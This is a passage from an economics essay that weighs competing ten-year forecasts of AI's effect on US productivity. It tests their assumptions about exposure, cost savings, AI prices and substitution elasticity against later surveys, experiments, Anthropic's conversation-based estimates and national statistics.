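Part of the increase from 27% to 40% comes from the customer service study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond. Acemoglu uses the study's average effect of 14%. Aghion and Bunel treat 14% as the gain in the first month and use 25% instead, because productivity rose as agents got used to the tool and stayed at 25% to 30% in later months. This change is well founded, since a ten-year forecast should reflect what workers achieve once they have learned to use AI. It raises the average of Acemoglu's two studies from 27% to 32.5%. If the 25% gain is converted to time saved, it becomes 20%, and the average becomes 30%.

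The rest of the increase comes from adding the programming experiment by Peng and colleagues. The three savings, 55.8%, 40% and 25%, average about 40%. Aghion and Bunel mention Acemoglu's objection to the programming experiment but don't answer it. A simple average also gives programming a third of the weight, as if a third of all exposed work resembled writing a small web server. Aghion and Bunel cite a French survey in which 72% of employers using AI reported that it improved their employees' performance. The survey suggests AI helps in many workplaces but doesn't show that the saving is 40%.

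Aghion and Bunel don't really disagree with Acemoglu about the labor share. They took 0.57 from his working paper, and he later revised the figure to 0.535. With the revised figure, their central estimate would be 0.64.

An estimate with the better-supported inputs would keep the exposed share at 20%, accept 50% for the profitable share, and use a 30% saving and the newer labor share:

0.20 × 0.50 × 0.30 × 0.535 = 0.016

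This is a gain of 1.6% over ten years, or 0.16 points a year. It is about two and a half times Acemoglu's figure and less than a quarter of Aghion and Bunel's. Most of the remaining gap between it and their estimate comes from the 60%.

### Research and competition

Aghion and Bunel expect some readers to find 0.68 too low. The formula covers only the production of goods and services, where AI speeds up growth until the whole economy has adopted it. After that, productivity stays higher but stops growing faster. They argue that AI could also help researchers produce new ideas, which would raise the growth rate permanently. For example, DeepMind's GNoME system has proposed millions of new materials, although scientists still have to test them in the laboratory. Aghion and Bunel do not estimate the size or timing of this effect.

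The theory allows a wide range of outcomes. *On the Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Growth and Employment* describes a model in which AI automates a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks each period, and income per person keeps growing in the long run. If AI instead automates every research task by some date, the model's stock of knowledge becomes infinite in finite time.

Weak competition could make 0.68 too high. The essay explains how it may have limited the gains from information technology. Computers made it cheaper for a firm to monitor each of its activities, so firms expanded into more products. The most efficient "superstar" firms earned higher profits on each product and expanded the most. Other firms then had less reason to innovate, because they would more often compete against a superstar. Growth rose at first and later slowed.

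US productivity growth fits this account. After the boom that Aghion and Bunel use as a guide, growth fell to 1.0% a year between 2008 and 2017, below the 1.4% before the boom, though those years also include the financial crisis. They worry that AI could hold back new firms sooner, because companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft already dominate the supply of data and computing power. They call for stronger competition policy but don't estimate how much weak competition would reduce growth. If AI followed the whole pattern of information technology, it would add 0.8 points a year for about a decade and then leave growth slower than before.

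## What later evidence says about the disputed assumptions

### Exposure and use

Almost half of the gap between the two forecasts comes from the exposed share, which Acemoglu puts at 20% and Aghion and Bunel at 60%. Both figures rest on judgments about what AI could do, but surveys and usage records now give some idea of how people use it.

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that *Fortune* reported in December 2026. Gallup found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it daily. These surveys measure how many firms and people use AI, whereas the formula uses the share of work affected. As an illustration, if the daily users did a quarter of their work with AI and nobody else used it, AI would affect about 4% of work. Acemoglu allows for 4.6% of GDP over the decade,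 and Aghion and Bunel's central case implies 30% (0.60 × 0.50).

The AI company Anthropic has studied individual tasks through people's conversations with its model Claude. In Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimated how long each job would have taken a competent professional without AI, and how long it took the user with AI. Anthropic matched the conversations to the US government's list of the tasks in each occupation. It then weighted each task by its share of the occupation's working time, which Claude also estimated, and by the occupation's share of total pay:

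labor productivity gain ≈ sum of [task's share of pay × ln(time without AI / time with AI)]

Tasks that did not appear in the conversations count as zero. The result is a gain in labor productivity of 1.8 percentage points a year for ten years, if every US workplace adopts AI in that time and the models never improve. The gain in TFP is about 1.1 points a year, still well above Aghion and Bunel's 0.68.

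Anthropic's estimate relies on a smaller share of work than Aghion and Bunel's. Claude estimated an average time saving of about 80%, so a typical task took a fifth as long, and the logarithm of 5 is 1.6. A total gain of roughly 18% then requires tasks worth about 11% of pay (0.18 / 1.6). That is close to the 10% implied by an exposed share of 20% and a profitable share of one half, so Anthropic's estimate is high because of the 80% time saving.

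The 11% depends on which tasks are counted. In its *Economic Index Report* of January 2026, Anthropic repeated the exercise on a million conversations, counting only tasks that came up at least 200 times. Anthropic chose this cutoff because it reproduced the earlier estimate of 1.8 points a year. Including every task with at least 15 conversations would have raised the estimate to about 5 points. A task that passes the cutoff counts in full, even if people give Claude only the instances it is suited to. The report also found that people had used AI for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of jobs, up from 36% in earlier work, but a teacher who discusses a lecture with Claude may still spend just as long giving it.

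Claude also fails at some tasks. When Anthropic multiplied each time saving by the task's success rate, the estimate fell to 1.2 points a year for ordinary Claude users and 1.0 for businesses that connect Claude to their own software. The usage data do not support an affected share of 30%, but they suggest that 4.6% is too low for a whole decade.

### The falling price of AI

The profitable share accounts for about a third of the gap. Acemoglu's baseline assumes no fall in AI costs, while Aghion and Bunel's central case assumes that the price of computing falls 22% a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the price of AI directly, as the lowest cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark test. That price has fallen 13-fold a year, or by about 92%. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about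 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

The cost of achieving a given benchmark score falls 75-fold a year right after a model first reaches it, but less than 5-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimated declines of 24.5-fold and 3.2-fold a year for two mathematics benchmarks. It also finds that much of the progress on benchmarks has depended on more expensive models, so a firm that always wants the best results doesn't see its bill shrink at these rates. Even the slowest of these declines is far faster than anything either side assumed in 2024.

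The AI model is only part of a task's cost, however. Suppose a worker spends $100 worth of time on a report. With AI, the model costs $2 and the worker spends $58 worth of time giving instructions, checking facts and rewriting, so the total is $60 and the saving is 40%. If the model's price falls 13-fold, the total drops to $58.15 and the saving rises to just under 42%. Even a free model would save only 42%. Halving the worker's $58 of time would raise the saving to about 70%.

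The same applies to the vision systems behind the 23% figure, whose cost is mostly engineering. Cheaper models matter more for AI agents, which work through many steps on their own and can use a lot of computing on a single task. Lower prices also let a firm afford a stronger model, which may need less checking. But checking is still necessary. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including the leading ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

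Aghion and Bunel were therefore right that costs would not stay fixed, and they underestimated how fast the price of AI would fall. But the price data still don't establish their assumption that 50% of the tasks exposed to AI would be profitable to automate.

### Time saved on each task

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) is the most ambitious attempt to update the estimate of labor cost savings. In its experiment, more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions, such as revising a financial report or analyzing a statistical test. Merali randomly assigned each person one of 13 language models or no AI. Tasks took about 26 minutes on average and paid $15, plus another $15 for work that expert graders rated highly.

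Excluding the bonus, people with AI earned 81% more per minute, equivalent to a time saving of about 45%. This is larger than Acemoglu's 27% and slightly larger than Aghion and Bunel's 40%. Grades also rose by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. Each additional year of model progress cut the time for a task by about 8%.

The gains were uneven. Merali found no statistically clear improvement on tasks that involved several steps in other software, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Participants had only a text chatbot, so current agents might do better. People also didn't use the models' full ability. On analytical tasks, the strongest models working alone averaged grades above 6, but people using AI averaged about 4.3 however good their model was.

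Merali then puts the results through Acemoglu's formula. He extends the 8% trend five years ahead, to the middle of the decade, when workers with AI would be 2.75 times as productive as workers without it, a gain of 175%. He treats every exposed task as profitable and keeps the original labor share of 0.57:

0.199 × 1.75 × 0.57 ≈ 0.20

This is the source of his estimate that AI could raise US productivity by about 20% in ten years. But the third term of the formula is a cost saving, and no saving can exceed 100%. Someone who works 2.75 times as fast needs 64% less time. With that figure the calculation becomes

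0.199 × 0.64 × 0.57 ≈ 0.07

or 7% over ten years, much the same as Aghion and Bunel's total. If only half of the exposed tasks are profitable, it is about 3.6%, or 0.36 points a year.

Savings on short tasks don't always carry over to larger pieces of work. Anthropic cites a randomized trial in which developers built complete software features and saved no time with AI. It also notes that most trials have found smaller savings than Claude's estimates, and that in some, the work took longer with AI. This is probably partly because developers building a feature also have to understand the existing program, decide how the feature should behave, and review and repair what the AI wrote. A saving of 40% or more now looks reasonable for self-contained analysis and writing, but not yet as an average over all the tasks that count as exposed to AI.

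### When savings are large

Savings of 64% or 80% are too large for Hulten's theorem to be accurate, so the total gain depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At an elasticity of zero, production needs tasks in fixed proportions, as a car needs one engine and four wheels. Below 1, tasks are complements, and those that improve slowly limit the gains from the rest. At exactly 1, as in the one-equation version of Zeira's model, each task keeps the same share of total cost however cheap it becomes.

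Let *s* be the share of costs that goes to the improved tasks, *c* their new unit cost as a fraction of the old one, and σ the elasticity. If other unit costs stay fixed, the cost of a unit of output falls from 1 to

P = [s·c^(1−σ) + (1 − s)]^(1/(1−σ))

or to c^s when σ is 1, and output per unit of cost rises by 1/P − 1. Suppose that tasks worth 30% of costs become 90% cheaper. With no substitution, P is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.73, and output per unit of cost rises by 37%. The table compares this with Aghion and Bunel's inputs, in which 30% of tasks become 22.8% cheaper (0.40 × 0.57).

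| Elasticity of substitution | Tasks 90% cheaper | Tasks 22.8% cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 7.3% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 7.7% |
| 1 | 100% | 8.1% |

The elasticity of substitution between tasks barely affects the estimates at the savings both sides assumed in 2024, so it can't explain a tenfold gap, but it matters a great deal when the savings are larger. When Anthropic lowered the elasticity within each occupation from 1 to 0.5, its estimate of AI's contribution to labor productivity growth fell from 1.8 percentage points a year to between 0.7 and 0.9. Allowing for Claude's failures as well lowered it to between 0.6 and 0.8, equivalent to roughly 0.4 to 0.5 points of TFP growth, which is below Aghion and Bunel's central case. With an elasticity of 1.5, which lets workers concentrate on the tasks that AI speeds up most, the labor productivity estimate before allowing for failures was 2.2 to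 2.6 points.

Evidence suggests that the elasticity is below 1. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use 0.3, partly because most studies find that capital and labor are hard to substitute for each other. They also note that the share of US business income that goes to information technology fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. If the elasticity were 1, the share would have held steady.

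### Machines that keep improving

Jones and Tonetti use a task model descended from Zeira's to ask where past TFP growth came from. As in his model, automating a task raises productivity only after the switch, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. They find that in US private business since 1950, the productivity of machines at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than that of people at theirs. At that rate, and with wages and the cost of capital unchanged, a task automated when machines and workers cost the same would cost about 30% less after ten years than if workers still did it.

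They also calculate that at least 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared if machines had improved just as fast but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. Better machines would have made the automated tasks ever cheaper, and nearly all spending would have gone to the remaining tasks.

These numbers rest on a rough measure of automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge which ones machines had taken over in each decade. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's figure, the minimum advantage of machines falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Machines plausibly have an advantage, but its size is uncertain.

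In the model, savings from AI can grow after adoption, which supports Aghion and Bunel, but there is also a reason for caution about large totals. Jones and Tonetti imagine AI doing cognitive work worth a third of GDP with infinite productivity. GDP rises by less than a fifth because the remaining tasks limit output. This calculation assumes that those tasks keep the same workers and equipment. If all the workers and equipment that AI freed moved into those tasks and were just as useful there, the gain would be about 78%. That is far more than either ten-year forecast, so bottlenecks alone don't rule out the higher one. How quickly displaced workers can move into other work matters as much as the elasticity.

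In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth speeds up slowly. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy instead behaves as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last tasks.

### Industries and demand

The four-term formula uses one average for the whole economy, although AI affects law and software much more than construction. Filippucci, Gal and Schief, economists at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), account for these differences in *Miracle or Myth?* (2024). They first apply Acemoglu's method to each industry separately, combining savings per task, exposure and a forecast of how many firms will adopt AI. They then feed the results into a model in which industries buy from one another and customers respond to prices.

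The second step can reduce the total. Suppose an industry with 20% of spending becomes 50% more productive and cuts its prices by a third. If customers buy the same quantities, its share of spending falls to about 14%, and the next improvement of the same size adds proportionally less to the total. Workers the industry no longer needs move to industries where AI does little. If customers instead buy much more at the lower price, the industry's share holds steady or grows. Lower prices also benefit other industries, since a manufacturer with no use for AI still pays less for legal advice.

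The 2024 version estimates annual gains of 0.25–0.6 percentage points for TFP and 0.4–0.9 for labor productivity. A later version raises the TFP range to 0.3–0.9, according to the abstract quoted in *奇跡か伝説か?* (himaginary, 2025), from a Japanese economics blog. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025), which reviews this and related work, puts the US figure at 0.3–0.7 and the gains in other large rich economies up to 50% lower.

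Even the bottom of the later range is more than four times Acemoglu's estimate, and Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 falls within that range. The first step uses Acemoglu's method, so the difference probably comes mostly from the inputs. The OECD range is therefore not independent evidence for the formula, but it shows that the total can stay above Acemoglu's estimate even after allowing for shifts in demand.

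### US productivity statistics

National statistics have begun to move in the direction the higher forecast implies. The economist Alex Imas originally wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the productivity gains found in experiments were not yet visible in the aggregate data. In March 2026, after a large upward revision to the data, he concluded that signs of those gains had appeared.

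US labor productivity has grown by 1.8% a year since 2019, according to Anthropic. If the gains from AI arrived evenly over the decade and capital kept pace with output, Acemoglu's estimate would raise that rate to about 1.9% and Aghion and Bunel's to about 3.0%. But neither side expects the gains to arrive evenly. Slow adoption would leave little extra growth in 2025 and 2026, even if the higher forecast for the decade is correct.

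Heavy spending on data centers also raises capital per worker, and therefore labor productivity, whether or not AI makes anyone more efficient. TFP growth excludes this effect, but it still rises when demand picks up and firms use their existing staff and equipment more fully. A revision large enough to change Imas's mind could be followed by another in the opposite direction.

By a rough calculation, the wait could be about eleven years. The forecasts differ by about 0.6 points of TFP growth a year. Suppose annual TFP growth typically strays from its trend by 1 point, and one year's deviation is unrelated to the next. The typical error in an average over *n* years is then 1/√n points, and the difference between the forecasts is twice that error when *n* is about 11. Even this assumes that economists know what the trend would have been without AI.
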